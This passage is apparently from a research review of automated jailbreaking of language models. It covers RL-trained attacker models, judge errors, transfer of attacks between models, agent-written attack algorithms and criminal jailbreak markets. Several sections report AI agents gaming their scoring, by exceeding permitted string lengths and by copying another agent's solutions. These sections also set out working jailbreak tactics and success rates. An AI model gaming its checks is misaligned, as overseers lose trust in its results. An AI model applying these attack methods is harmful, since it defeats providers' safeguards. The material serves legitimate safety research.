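| Target | Direct training | Curriculum of models | Transluce's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
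| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

On Gemma, both aided methods did far better than direct training. Two of the three direct runs almost never succeeded, so nearly all of the 7.0% comes from the third, which must have succeeded in roughly a fifth of its attempts. On GPT-OSS, direct training slightly outperformed the curriculum and came within seven points of Transluce's reward. An outsider who can only read the target's replies would therefore have been much less successful than someone with the weights when attacking Gemma, but only slightly less successful when attacking GPT-OSS. Two targets are too few to tell which result is typical.

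In September 2025, Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt of Transluce reported training attacker models, which they call investigator agents, jointly on 48 tasks. Burzyński and colleagues, who later took their own goals from this set, say the Transluce team tried both the reward described above and training that used only the target's replies, and also considered combining rewards from several targets. The team hypothesized that direct training might work with several related goals because they form a natural curriculum, in which some goals are easier and what works on them carries over to the others. The results on GPT-OSS are consistent with this. However, the eight training goals didn't help two of the three direct runs on Gemma, so a mixed set of goals isn't always enough.

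It is unclear why Transluce's reward did best with eight goals and so badly with one. In many of the failed single-goal runs, the attacker was still refusing to write attacks when training ended. Burzyński and colleagues tried two fixes on one goal. Removing the attacker's refusals before training worked in one run out of three, and using much larger groups did not work in any.

Transluce built on earlier work that used a different kind of reward. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to work backwards from a behaviour to an input that would cause it, then used reinforcement learning to raise the likelihood that the target would produce the behaviour. This reward is graded, so it can reflect a rise from one in a billion to one in a million even when no attack has visibly succeeded. But computing it requires the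 probabilities behind the target's text, which many commercial products don't show.

### Small attackers, larger targets

A trained attacker can be much smaller than its target. Nellessen and Kachman trained a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters to attack the version with 32 billion. The target acted as an assistant with access to simulated email, bank records and other private data. The attacker could only talk to the assistant, and tried to get it to do things it would normally refuse, such as handing over someone's identity documents.

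On 41 held-out tasks, 67.0% of the trained attacker's attempts succeeded. Without this training, the same model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts when given written instructions on how to attack. The assistant refused 10.0% of the trained attacker's attempts, down from 66.8%. Exam scores would probably not have predicted most of this improvement.

With ten attempts per task, the attacker broke only 80.4% of tasks. If every task had a 67% chance per attempt, ten attempts would break almost all of them, so the attacker evidently broke most tasks almost every time and failed almost completely on about a fifth. Nellessen and Kachman also report that the average number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3, but that average excludes tasks on which no attempt succeeded.

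These tasks were hard but not impossible for the untrained attacker. Nellessen and Kachman kept only those on which it succeeded in 1 to 6 of 100 attempts. For training they used tasks on which it succeeded 6% to 20% of the time, so a group of 64 attempts would nearly always include a success. Their result is therefore weak evidence about goals as hard as those in the single-goal experiments on Gemma. The held-out tasks may also closely resemble the training tasks, because the team produced most of its collection by changing details such as file names and document types in a smaller number of scenarios.

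Nellessen and Kachman then tried the attacker on models it had not trained against. It succeeded in 57.8% of attempts on DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Not all of this was due to training, since the untrained model reached 26.1% and 40.7% when told the goal in plain words and given no advice on how to attack. On Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, the trained attacker scored 1.0% or less, slightly worse than the untrained model did when given attack instructions.

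A developer may want an attacker that works for goals nobody anticipated during its training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tried to train one. They started with Qwen3 8B, a safety-trained model, and described each goal to it in ordinary language. The goals came from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for vulnerabilities, and included things such as malware and data leaks as well as harmful text. One language model wrote a rubric for each goal, and another used it to score the target's replies during training.

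The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goals it had trained on, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. Training helped much less on goals that were new to it, where the attacker succeeded 29.35% of the time and the untrained model 20.87%. The targets in both tests were Qwen3 8B itself and Gemma 3 12B.

Some of the difference may come from how the team measured success. A language model scored attacks on the familiar goals using the marking guides, while garak's own detectors, which mostly look for fixed patterns, scored attacks on the new ones. The trained model may have learned to satisfy the guides in particular. On a few of the new goals, both the trained and the untrained model scored zero because the automatic preparation had changed the goal so much that the detector no longer tested for it.

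Padmakumar and colleagues kept the attacker that did best on familiar goals, but another, trained against Qwen3 8B, reached a 37.8% success rate on the new ones. On some new goals, success peaked early in training and then declined, while results on familiar goals kept improving. A developer who selects an attacker by its performance on familiar goals may therefore get one that is worse at finding unknown weaknesses.

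### Which design choices matter

These experiments differ in almost everything, so it's hard to tell which part of the training produced the results. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) varied one choice at a time. It used an unusual attacker, in which a small neural network chose from a fixed list of ways to rewrite an input and a separate language model did the rewriting. The targets were also small, with up to about four billion parameters. The findings may not carry over to a language model that learns to write attacks itself.

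The team paid particular attention to graded scores. The table shows success rates on targets without filters. "Unchanged requests" means the team sent the forbidden requests as they were.

| Target | Unchanged requests | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

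The graded reward did slightly better on the two Llama models, but the confidence intervals overlap. The yes-or-no reward did clearly better on the other two. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues placed filters before and after the target, which made successes rarer, the graded reward did better in every combination they tried.

They suggest that partial credit helps when successes are rare but can mislead the attacker when they are common. Their graded reward measured how similar the reply was to a reference answer, and a reply can be similar without containing anything harmful. If an attacker already succeeds often enough to learn from real successes, this reward can teach it to elicit similar but harmless replies instead. The explanation is consistent with how sparse rewards work, but the team didn't test it separately.

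*David vs. Goliath* also measured the effect of partial credit. Its attacker received a full reward for completing a task and partial credit from a judge for a coherent strategy. Without the partial credit, the success rate on the held-out tasks dropped from 67.0% to 58.5%. The improvement from partial credit is modest, as one would expect when some attempts at the training tasks already succeeded.

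Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that longer sequences of rewriting helped on the Llama models, hurt on Qwen3 4B and made little difference on Tiny Aya. They nevertheless name graded rewards and longer sequences as the main drivers of success.

Other choices had more consistent effects. Giving the attacker a longer list of rewriting methods made it worse on all targets, probably because it had more options to try with the same amount of training. Training on a modest selection of questions worked better than training on the full collection, and training on very few questions worked worst. A bonus for reaching a set level of success did not improve results, and the two learning algorithms performed about equally well.

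### Repeating one trick

R(θ) does not reward variety. Suppose an attacker knows two tricks, one that works 60% of the time and another that works 50%. If it uses them equally often, it succeeds in 55% of attempts, so training pushes it towards using only the first. If the developer then repairs the weakness behind the first trick, the specialised attacker's success rate drops to zero, while an attacker that used both equally would still succeed in 25% of attempts. This may not matter to a criminal with one goal, but for a developer it is the same drawback as with the "invisible" questions of 2022.

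Later attackers show the same tendency. In separate training runs by Nellessen and Kachman, the attackers all learned variants of one style, short messages worded like technical instructions. The researchers had expected elaborate social manipulation over several messages. An attacker that could send only one message reached almost the same peak success rate as one that could send three (73.1% and 77.4%). Burzyński and colleagues found similar strategies in attackers they had trained separately, with different random seeds and for different substances.

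Independent runs may agree because the target has one large weakness that every search finds, or because the attackers share a habit from the model they all started from. In the second case, the target could have other weaknesses that none of the attackers would find. Both studies used only one model as the attacker, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Training attackers from several different starting models would be a better test than repeating the same training with new seeds.

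To keep the attacker from repeating itself, researchers usually penalize it for moving too far from the starting model, as Perez and colleagues already did. In one comparison by Burzyński and colleagues, two of three runs without this penalty ended with the attacker writing nearly the same input every time. When the penalty was too strong, most runs failed. To train their investigator models, Li and colleagues added a separate objective that repeatedly searches for new kinds of input.

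To get varied attacks, Padmakumar and colleagues mainly varied the attacker's instructions. Each instruction included a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise the request, and the attacks tended to follow these suggestions. The variety therefore came largely from the model that wrote the suggestions, and it's doubtful that the attacker would find many disguises on its own. They also tried rewarding variety directly. In some runs the attacks became more varied and more successful on new goals, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

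To measure variety, they converted each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the attacks' average similarity. The trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Among the trained attackers, those that succeeded more often tended to produce more varied attacks, so a high success rate needn't mean that an attacker relies on one trick.

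A similarity score only indirectly measures whether two attacks exploit different faults, because attacks that use different words and topics can still exploit the same one. A developer could check more directly by retraining the target to resist one group of attacks and counting how many of the others still work, but this takes far more effort than comparing texts.

### Inputs that fool the judge

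A second gap in the objective is that R(θ) averages the judge's verdicts, not actual breaches. An input that gets the judge to count a harmless reply as a success earns the same reward as a real jailbreak, so training reinforces it just as strongly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require the attacker to intend any deception, because training favours whatever scores well.

Let b be the chance that an attempt produces a real breach, t the share of real breaches that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as breaches. Then

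P(judge returns 1) = b·t + (1 − b)·f

A judge's mistakes distort training much more when real successes are rare. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 is a real breach, and that the judge recognises every breach but also mistakes 1% of harmless replies for breaches. In 10,000 attempts, the attacker receives one reward for a real breach and about 100 for the judge's mistakes, so it learns almost entirely how to cause more mistakes. A good judge will be wrong much less often than this about plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. But even with an error rate of one in 10,000, about half of the rewards would be false. Anything that makes real successes more common early in training, such as an easier target, makes the rewards more reliable.

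Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how often judges are wrong. They ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, used one automated judge to pick out the replies it considered harmful, and had people label 6,642 of these. The people rated only 1,437 as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper gives the correct counts but swaps the two percentages.) The labellers were lenient about quality and counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

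The team then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The first judge had already accepted every reply in the selection, so the easy cases, mainly plain refusals, were missing. The same judges would get a much higher share right over all the replies that an attack produces. But the difficult cases are what matter for training by reward, because an attacker earns its rewards from replies that a judge has accepted.

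Some attacks benefit more than others from a judge's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that false successes disproportionately helped an attack that makes thousands of slightly altered attempts and keeps the best reply. With so many replies, the attack is likely to find one that the judge wrongly counts as a success, even though it isn't designed to exploit the judge. Training by reward adds direct pressure to exploit these mistakes, because rewarding an attacker for a false success makes it more likely to produce similar ones.

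Schwinn and colleagues propose correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the proportion of its positive verdicts that people confirm. With a precision of 50%, a reported 60% becomes 30%. The correction is reasonable for single attempts, though it leaves out any breaches the judge missed. It can be too severe when the reported rate is the share of requests broken within many attempts. If the judge has accepted five different replies to one request, each with a 50% chance of being a real breach, the chance that at least one is real is about 97%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several accepted replies per request, which makes a verdict on the request more reliable.

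Reading a sample of the successes is the most direct check, but it's slow and requires knowledge of the subject. Scoring the attacker with a judge it did not train against takes less work. Padmakumar and colleagues did this with garak's detectors. They saw few signs of reward hacking in their main experiments, which covered many goals, each with its own marking guide. In earlier trials with one goal and one fixed detector, the attacks were simpler and more of them exploited the detector. A trick that fools one fixed test will probably fail on most tests in a large, varied set.

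Burzyński and colleagues had five other judge models re-score a sample of their results. Different judges agreed 77.7% to 89.6% of the time on whether an attack had succeeded. The original judge gave the same verdict only 92.9% of the time when asked twice, so some of the disagreement was chance. That judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the two targets, and it tended to score its own replies higher than the other judges did. The success rates on GPT-OSS in the tables above may therefore be somewhat too high. Even when several judges agree, they may all be wrongly accepting a reply that sounds convincing but is nonsense.

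Mohammedalamen and colleagues avoided judge models because of the errors that Schwinn and colleagues had found. They counted a reply as a success if it was similar enough to a reference answer and contained no typical refusal words. But the reference answers came from another language model and may include refusals. A target could get credit for matching one, which the team acknowledges can inflate success rates.

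The problem is smaller when the breach is an action. Nellessen and Kachman's software gave full reward only if the assistant had carried out the forbidden operation with the right details or had revealed the private data. A judge model still awarded partial credit, but the attacker reached 58.5% without that credit, so most of the result doesn't depend on the judge.

No program can check in the same way whether technical instructions would work. The judge in the curriculum experiments had to decide whether each answer was technically credible, and the models that re-scored its verdicts differed most in how closely they examined technical credibility. Burzyński and colleagues say they would probably need human experts to be confident in the scores.

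## Carrying an attack from a practice model to the real target

Training an attacker model by reward can take many thousands of attempts, most of which fail. On a commercial service, each attempt costs money and reveals the attacker's aim to the provider, and repeated attempts may get the account closed. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on about 17,000 prompts and compared 99 training settings, or roughly 1.7 million attempts. They made none of these attempts on the models they meant to attack. Even in the final test, they left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro because a handful of forbidden prompts could have got the researchers banned.

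An attacker can develop an attack on a practice target, a model or simulator that stands in for the real one. The attack then has to transfer, meaning that what worked on the practice target also works on the real target. The attacker may carry over a finished text, an attacker model that can write new texts, or only an algorithm for finding them.

### What a practice target leaves out

The obvious practice target is an open-weight model. The attacker can run it in private as often as the hardware allows, and can compute gradients on it. But it has its own safety training, not the target's, and it lacks the filters, standing instructions and monitoring of a commercial product. If a product checks both the user's input and the model's reply, an attack has to get through three stages:

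P(breach) = P(input passes) × P(model complies, given that the input passed) × P(reply passes, given that the model complied)

Practice on a model without filters improves only an attack's chance of getting the model to comply. Suppose an attack gets both the practice model and the target model to comply 60% of the time. If the target's input filter lets through 20% of the attacks and its output filter lets through half of the harmful replies, the attack succeeds against the whole system 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5).

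A safety classifier, which labels text as safe or unsafe, takes less compute to practise on than a large language model. Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, an open-weight classifier from Meta, in place of the target throughout training. Their attacker was a small language model that replaces a few words in a request. They rewarded it for lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and hoped that the same kind of change would get harmful answers out of other models.

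The table gives success rates on those other models, with PAIR, which can react to the target's own replies, for comparison.

| Target | Judge | Untrained attacker | Trained on the classifier | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 4 | 13.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenAI's moderation service | 14.7% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama Guard 4 | 84.5% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
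| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's moderation service | 38.5% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama Guard 4 | 2.3% | 7.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI's moderation service | 15.6% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

Training helped in all six rows, but by more than about five points in only one. On GPT-5.4-mini, the newest target, the gains were 5.1 and 0.4 points, with standard errors of around three to four points. The choice of judge mattered more than the training.

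A weak result is not surprising, because the classifier only judges whether a text looks harmful, while the target must decide whether to answer it and then write the answer. Rewording a request can get it past the classifier, but the target may still refuse it, or the new wording may be so garbled that even a compliant target gives no useful answer. Practice scores also predicted later success poorly. Four versions of the attacker did equally well on the prompts used to compare them, but their success rates on a separate set ranged from 78% to 98%.

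A simulator is a model trained or instructed to answer as the target would. It can include features that a bare model lacks, such as a made-up mailbox or a copy of a filter, but only those its builder knows about. An attacker may learn to exploit places where the simulator differs from the target, much as it can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Copying the target's refusals accurately would also require sending the target many forbidden requests, which the attacker was trying to avoid.

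### When attacks transfer and when they fail

An imitation can be useful without those refusals. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that transfer depends on how strongly a jailbreak works on the practice model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They then fine-tuned practice models only on the target's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks developed on these imitations transferred better. An outsider could collect such answers without sending any prompt that breaks a rule.

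Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. If they are right, two models with different safety training can still share weaknesses because they learned from similar material.

Similarity between the practice model and the target may explain one of the better-known successes. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised a string of text on Vicuna 7B and added it to requests for closed models, all of which are now old. The attack succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, which at the time ran largely on GPT-3.5, so Vicuna was a rough imitation of the one target on which the attack worked well.

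A shared developer may help for the same reason. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. It paired closed models from two companies with open-weight models from the same companies, and paired a third target, GPT-4o, with an open-weight model that the researchers expected to behave similarly. Attacks transferred better with these pairings than with random ones.

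Attacks don't always transfer well between models of the same family, though. *JailBound* (2026) tested attacks from Qwen2.5 14B on many other models. The average transfer rate was 56.5% on the larger Qwen2.5 32B but only 35.5% on the smallest Qwen2.5, while Llama 3.2 1B, from a different developer, reached 50.2%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had the lowest rates, and Google's Gemini models fell in between.

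These averages combine two sets of attacks. One came from the most aggressive solutions found on the practice model, and the other from states in which that model's safety behaviour was especially sensitive. The second set transferred better to all ten Qwen and Llama models, by 9 to 21 points. *JailBound* suggests that the aggressive attacks fitted the practice model too closely. Angell and colleagues found that stronger jailbreaks transfer better. Both can be true, because a strong attack may rely on a weakness that many models share or on a quirk of one model, and we can't tell which from its score on the practice model alone. Practising on several models at once should favour the shared weaknesses, because exploiting a quirk of one model doesn't help against the others.

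*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a reason why jailbreaks fail to transfer. It argues that a jailbreak adds text the model treats as important, so the model gives less weight to the harmful words in the request. For one attack, the added string accounted for 63% of the perceived importance on the practice model but only 35% on the target, which left more weight on the harmful words. The explanation is plausible, but the shift in importance could accompany a refusal without causing it.

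Transfer also seems to depend on whether the attack moves to a larger or a smaller model. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks found on other open-weight models did less well on the largest one tested, and the paper recommends practicing on larger models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak developed on Llama 3 70B that also worked on OPT-125m, a model several hundred times smaller. This is weak evidence of transfer, because OPT-125m was never trained to refuse requests.

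For its hardest test, *ContextualJailbreak* took 40 attacks developed on one open-weight model and sent them unchanged to closed commercial models. Claude Opus refused 26 of them outright and Claude Sonnet refused 25, while the OpenAI and Google models each refused between zero and four. In *JailBound*, by contrast, OpenAI's models were among the hardest targets. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the attacks differed and a reply that isn't an outright refusal may still contain little that is harmful. Anthropic's models were among the more resistant in both papers.

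The summary of a September 2026 CyberScoop interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, refers more broadly to jailbreaks found on small open-weight models "that transferred straight to frontier systems". It names no study or models and gives no success rates. The OpenAI and Google results in *ContextualJailbreak* make it believable that some attacks do this, but it doesn't follow that most do, or that they get past every provider's safeguards.

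Most of these experiments transferred fixed texts, which stay the same when the target refuses. An attacker model can write something new for each target, but it may have learned tactics that work only on the target it practised on. That would be consistent with Nellessen and Kachman's attacker, which transferred very unevenly.

### Attack algorithms written by coding agents

*Claudini* (2026) carried over algorithms for finding attacks rather than the attacks themselves. It used coding agents, language models that write and run programs, to look for better algorithms. The agents wrote a program, ran it on a practice task, read the results and wrote another version, mostly without human help. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6.

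The algorithms search for a string x that makes a model produce a chosen output. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. If the chosen output consists of the tokens t₁ to t_T, and c is the rest of the input, the search tries to minimise

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | c, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to T

The loss L is low when the model is almost certain to write the chosen output. These searches need the target's probabilities, and the best of them also use gradients. Every test in *Claudini* therefore assumed full access to the target's parameters.

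The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and the attacks aimed to make it answer "safe". The agents developed their algorithms on one harmful request to this same model, and the researchers then tested them on 40 other requests about weapons of mass destruction. The best earlier algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of these, while the best algorithms from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. The earlier algorithms had fitted the development request more closely but did worse on new ones. This test involved no transfer between models. A success meant only that the classifier let the request through, and a language model behind it might still have refused.

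The second test did involve different models. The agents developed their algorithms on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, trying to make each model output random tokens. The researchers then ran the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had hardened against prompt injection. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after automatic tuning. *Claudini* calls the practice models unrelated to this target. This slightly overstates the difference, because the target derives from Llama 3.3 and one practice model was Llama 2, but neither the hardening nor the prompt-injection task was part of development.

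In these test cases, the injected text had to make the model print one particular word instead of following the user's instruction. Getting an assistant to find a private document and send it to a stranger would be considerably harder. The algorithm transferred to Meta-SecAlign, but it still used that model's gradients to search for a new string for each attack, so the 100% result doesn't measure whether strings found on one model work on another. Someone who sees only a commercial product's replies couldn't run the algorithm on it. They could run it on an open-weight model and try the resulting strings on the product, but *Claudini* did not test this.

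The algorithms did not transfer equally well to every model. On the random-token task, the two best averaged a loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older algorithm. But several older algorithms beat both on Llama 2 7B, even though the agents had practised on that model, and one untuned older algorithm beat both on Gemma 2 2B.

Most of the progress came from recombining published methods and adjusting their settings. The agents started with a library of 33 earlier attacks and their results. When Opus 4.6 started with only one of these, plus internet access, its best loss on Qwen2.5 7B was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Recombination was still enough for the agent to beat the best result of conventional automatic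 tuning by its sixth experiment.

The agents also exploited their own scoring rules. In one run, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements, then exceeded the permitted string length and started new searches from earlier winning strings. The practice score improved a lot, but performance on the held-out requests did not. A GPT-5.5 agent looked up the solutions of a Claude agent using the same computers, and the researchers had to stop and rewind the run.

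*Claudini* argues that any new defence should, at a minimum, survive an agent-driven search of this kind. That seems reasonable for developers, who have full access to their own models. The experiment gives much less reason to expect a sudden improvement in attacks by outsiders, and the researchers say their results are not a step change in jailbreak strength.

### Learning during the attack

An attacker can also keep practising on the real target. The attacker in *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates its weights during the attack and needs only the target's replies to do so. It makes a group of attempts at one forbidden request, scores the replies, adjusts a small set of added weights and repeats. It discards the adjustments when it moves on to another request or target.

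Training by reward normally raises the average score, whereas an attacker with many attempts needs only one success. Hu and colleagues therefore changed the formula for the advantage. For n attempts with scores s₁ to s_n,

advantageᵢ = e^(β·sᵢ) / Σ e^(β·sⱼ) − 1/n, with the sum running over j = 1 to n

The parameter β controls how strongly training favours the best attempts. The scores give partial credit, so four attempts might score 0, 0, 2 and 3. The earlier formula turns these scores into advantages of about −0.96, −0.96, +0.58 and +1.35. With β = 2, the new formula gives about −0.25, −0.25, −0.13 and +0.63, so training makes the second-best attempt less likely even though its score is well above the mean, and reinforces only the best. Hu and colleagues raise β from round to round so that early updates reinforce a wider range of attempts.

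Tests of the method used 200 HarmBench requests and four targets: Llama 3 8B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The three attackers were all versions of Qwen2.5 7B. One worked from a short instruction, another followed a fixed rewriting procedure, and the third was the already trained Jailbreak-R1. With 120 attempts per request, the average success rate was 55.9% without updates and 72.4% with them. Updates raised the success rate in all 12 combinations of attacker and target, by 9 to 23 percentage points.

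Both versions start from the same attacker and get the same number of attempts, so comparing them shows how much the weight updates help. On Llama 3 8B, the instructed attacker broke 7.5% of the requests in one attempt. With 120 attempts, it broke 49.0% with fixed weights and 66.0% with updates. Of the total gain of 58.5 points, 41.5 came from making more attempts and 17 from learning.

The budgets were equal only in attack attempts. For part of the score, Hu and colleagues sent each reply back to the target for rating, which added a query per attempt. On a commercial service, these queries would cost money and show the provider more harmful text, though an attacker could have a different model do the rating. The extra queries probably don't explain the gain, at least on Llama 3 8B, where the fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the updated one. Hu and colleagues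 measured this for only one combination and don't claim it holds elsewhere.

The choice of judge affects the result more. The main judge is a HarmBench classifier whose scores also guided the updates, so the attacker may have learned to satisfy that particular classifier. Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash re-score the instructed attacker's final results, first with the same question and then with a stricter one that required the reply to be actually useful. Each cell gives the rate without updates, then the rate with them.

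| Target | Original judge | Gemini, same question | Gemini, stricter question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% → 66.0% | 37.5% → 45.5% | 25.5% → 31.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.5% → 47.5% | 3.5% → 7.5% | 2.5% → 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.0% → 71.5% | 36.5% → 49.5% | 26.5% → 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% → 44.0% | 23.5% → 35.5% | 17.5% → 27.5% |

The updated attacker leads in every comparison, so the improvement seems real. But its average lead in this table falls from 19 points with the original judge to 7.5 with the strictest, and on GPT-OSS-20B most of the supposed successes disappear. The paper claims that the effect does not shrink under stricter judging, which is roughly true of the ratios but not of the differences in points. The strict figures may be somewhat too low, since Gemini judged only one selected reply per request and another of the 120 might have passed.

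Hu and colleagues also report that updating broke 23% to 69% of the requests on which the fixed attacker had failed. These percentages probably overstate the benefit of updating, because the fixed attacker failed on some requests by bad luck and would have broken some of them in a second run.

The attacker may partly be learning to stop refusing. In both cases the paper follows in detail, the attacker initially refused to write an attack. Removing its refusals beforehand, as other researchers have done, might have achieved some of the same gain. But fewer refusals are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Jailbreak-R1 had already learned to write jailbreaks and still improved by 12.5 to 23 points.

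The method is also sensitive to its design. On Llama 3 8B, most changes to a single component lowered the success rate to between 46% and 56%, close to the 49.0% achieved without any updates.

Jailbreak-R1 provides some of the better evidence that practising on one model helps an attacker against another. It came out in June 2025, before GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it cannot have trained on either. With 120 attempts and fixed weights, it succeeded on 47.0% and 58.5% of the requests against these two targets, compared with 27.5% and 27.0% for the instructed attacker. With weight updates, it reached 70.0% and 76.5%, so an attacker can evidently practise on one model and then adapt to another. However, all four of Jailbreak-R1's figures come from the more lenient judge.

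The finished texts carried over less well. Hu and colleagues took the instructed attacker's final text for each request and sent it to a different target. Texts developed on Llama 3 8B with updates succeeded on 29.0% of the requests with GPT-4.1-mini and 7.5% with GPT-OSS-20B. Both rates are higher than the 8.0% and 1.0% that the untrained attacker achieved with a single fresh attempt, although the scoring differed slightly. Texts developed without updates did no better in any of the three pairings tested, so adapting to one target did not make the texts less useful on others.

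Hu and colleagues also placed one of three input filters in front of Llama 3 8B while the attack was running, so the attacker could learn from being blocked. The filters lowered the updated attacker's success rate by 14.5 to 18.5 points, almost exactly as much as they lowered the fixed attacker's, so its lead stayed at about 13 points with each filter. The experiment doesn't cover output filters, or an input filter added only after the attacker has practised without one.

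None of the four targets was a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Hu and colleagues did not test the method against account closures. The method learns from its failures, so it has to be able to keep trying. In the two cases described in detail, both on GPT-4.1-mini, the first success came after at least 32 and 56 failed attempts. OpenAI offers that model only through its own commercial service, so closing the attacker's account before the first success would have stopped either attack, unless the attacker had other accounts.

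## Who has attacker models outside the laboratories

Researchers built all the attacker models described so far. Criminals and state hacking groups also get past the safeguards of commercial models, but they don't need an attacker model to do it. They can write jailbreaks by hand or buy access to a commercial model that someone else has jailbroken. They can also use unrestricted models, which other criminals sell for purposes such as writing malware. These are usually open-weight models with their refusals removed. Handwritten jailbreaks and resold access are well documented, but claims about unrestricted criminal models are harder to verify. Recent threat reports from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic include no confirmed case of an adversary with a model trained to attack other models.

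### Jailbreaks written by hand

In the cases companies have made public, people mostly jailbreak models themselves, using simple methods. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes hackers who reword a refused request, spread it over several messages or claim a job that would justify it. Microsoft also found that Coral Sleet, a North Korean group, had jailbroken a model to get malicious code.

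Google regularly reports on the misuse of its Gemini models. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week, but the model refused to help it create anything that broke Google's rules. The May edition sorts attacks by technique, and its entry for jailbreaks mentions only false stories involving security experts.

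Simple methods can still lead to serious attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into about thirty organisations. A few attempts succeeded. Claude was attacking computer networks, not other language models.

Some criminals don't need a jailbreak. Google found malware, which it calls HONESTCUE, that uses Gemini to write one part of its code while it runs. Out of context, the request to Gemini looks like ordinary programming, and Google thinks people are unlikely to consider it malicious.

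### What sellers offer and what buyers get

Providers close accounts that break their rules, so criminals trade in access. *AI in the underground*, a survey of criminal forums by the security company Sophos, found sellers offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. An access key lets a program use a commercial model at the account owner's expense. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, found offers of jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 on the messaging service Telegram. It also found people discussing jailbreaks for two newer Claude models within about a week of their release, though it describes these jailbreaks only as alleged.

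Much of the access sold in this market is stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who search public code, mobile apps and websites for API keys that customers have exposed by mistake. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys. The provider attributes activity on a stolen key to the key's legitimate owner, at least at first.

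Buyers can't be sure which model they are getting. Xanthorox's seller advertised it as a private, purpose-built AI for crime, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, so customers were buying resold access to jailbroken commercial models. Anthropic found that a group it calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

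Google concludes that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones. Xanthorox is only one example, though, and Sophos did not verify what the sellers of similar products claim. Sellers advertise one of these products, Apex AI, as help with payment-card fraud, hacking and malware. Criminals can also get an unrestricted model by removing the refusals from an open-weight one, which is much easier than training a new model. If they run it on their own hardware, no provider can see what they ask or close their account.

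### From a tutorial to a product

The case of a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim shows how quickly someone can build a product on jailbroken models. In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026), who works for the security company Cato Networks, describes Trim's activity on a Russian-language crime forum.

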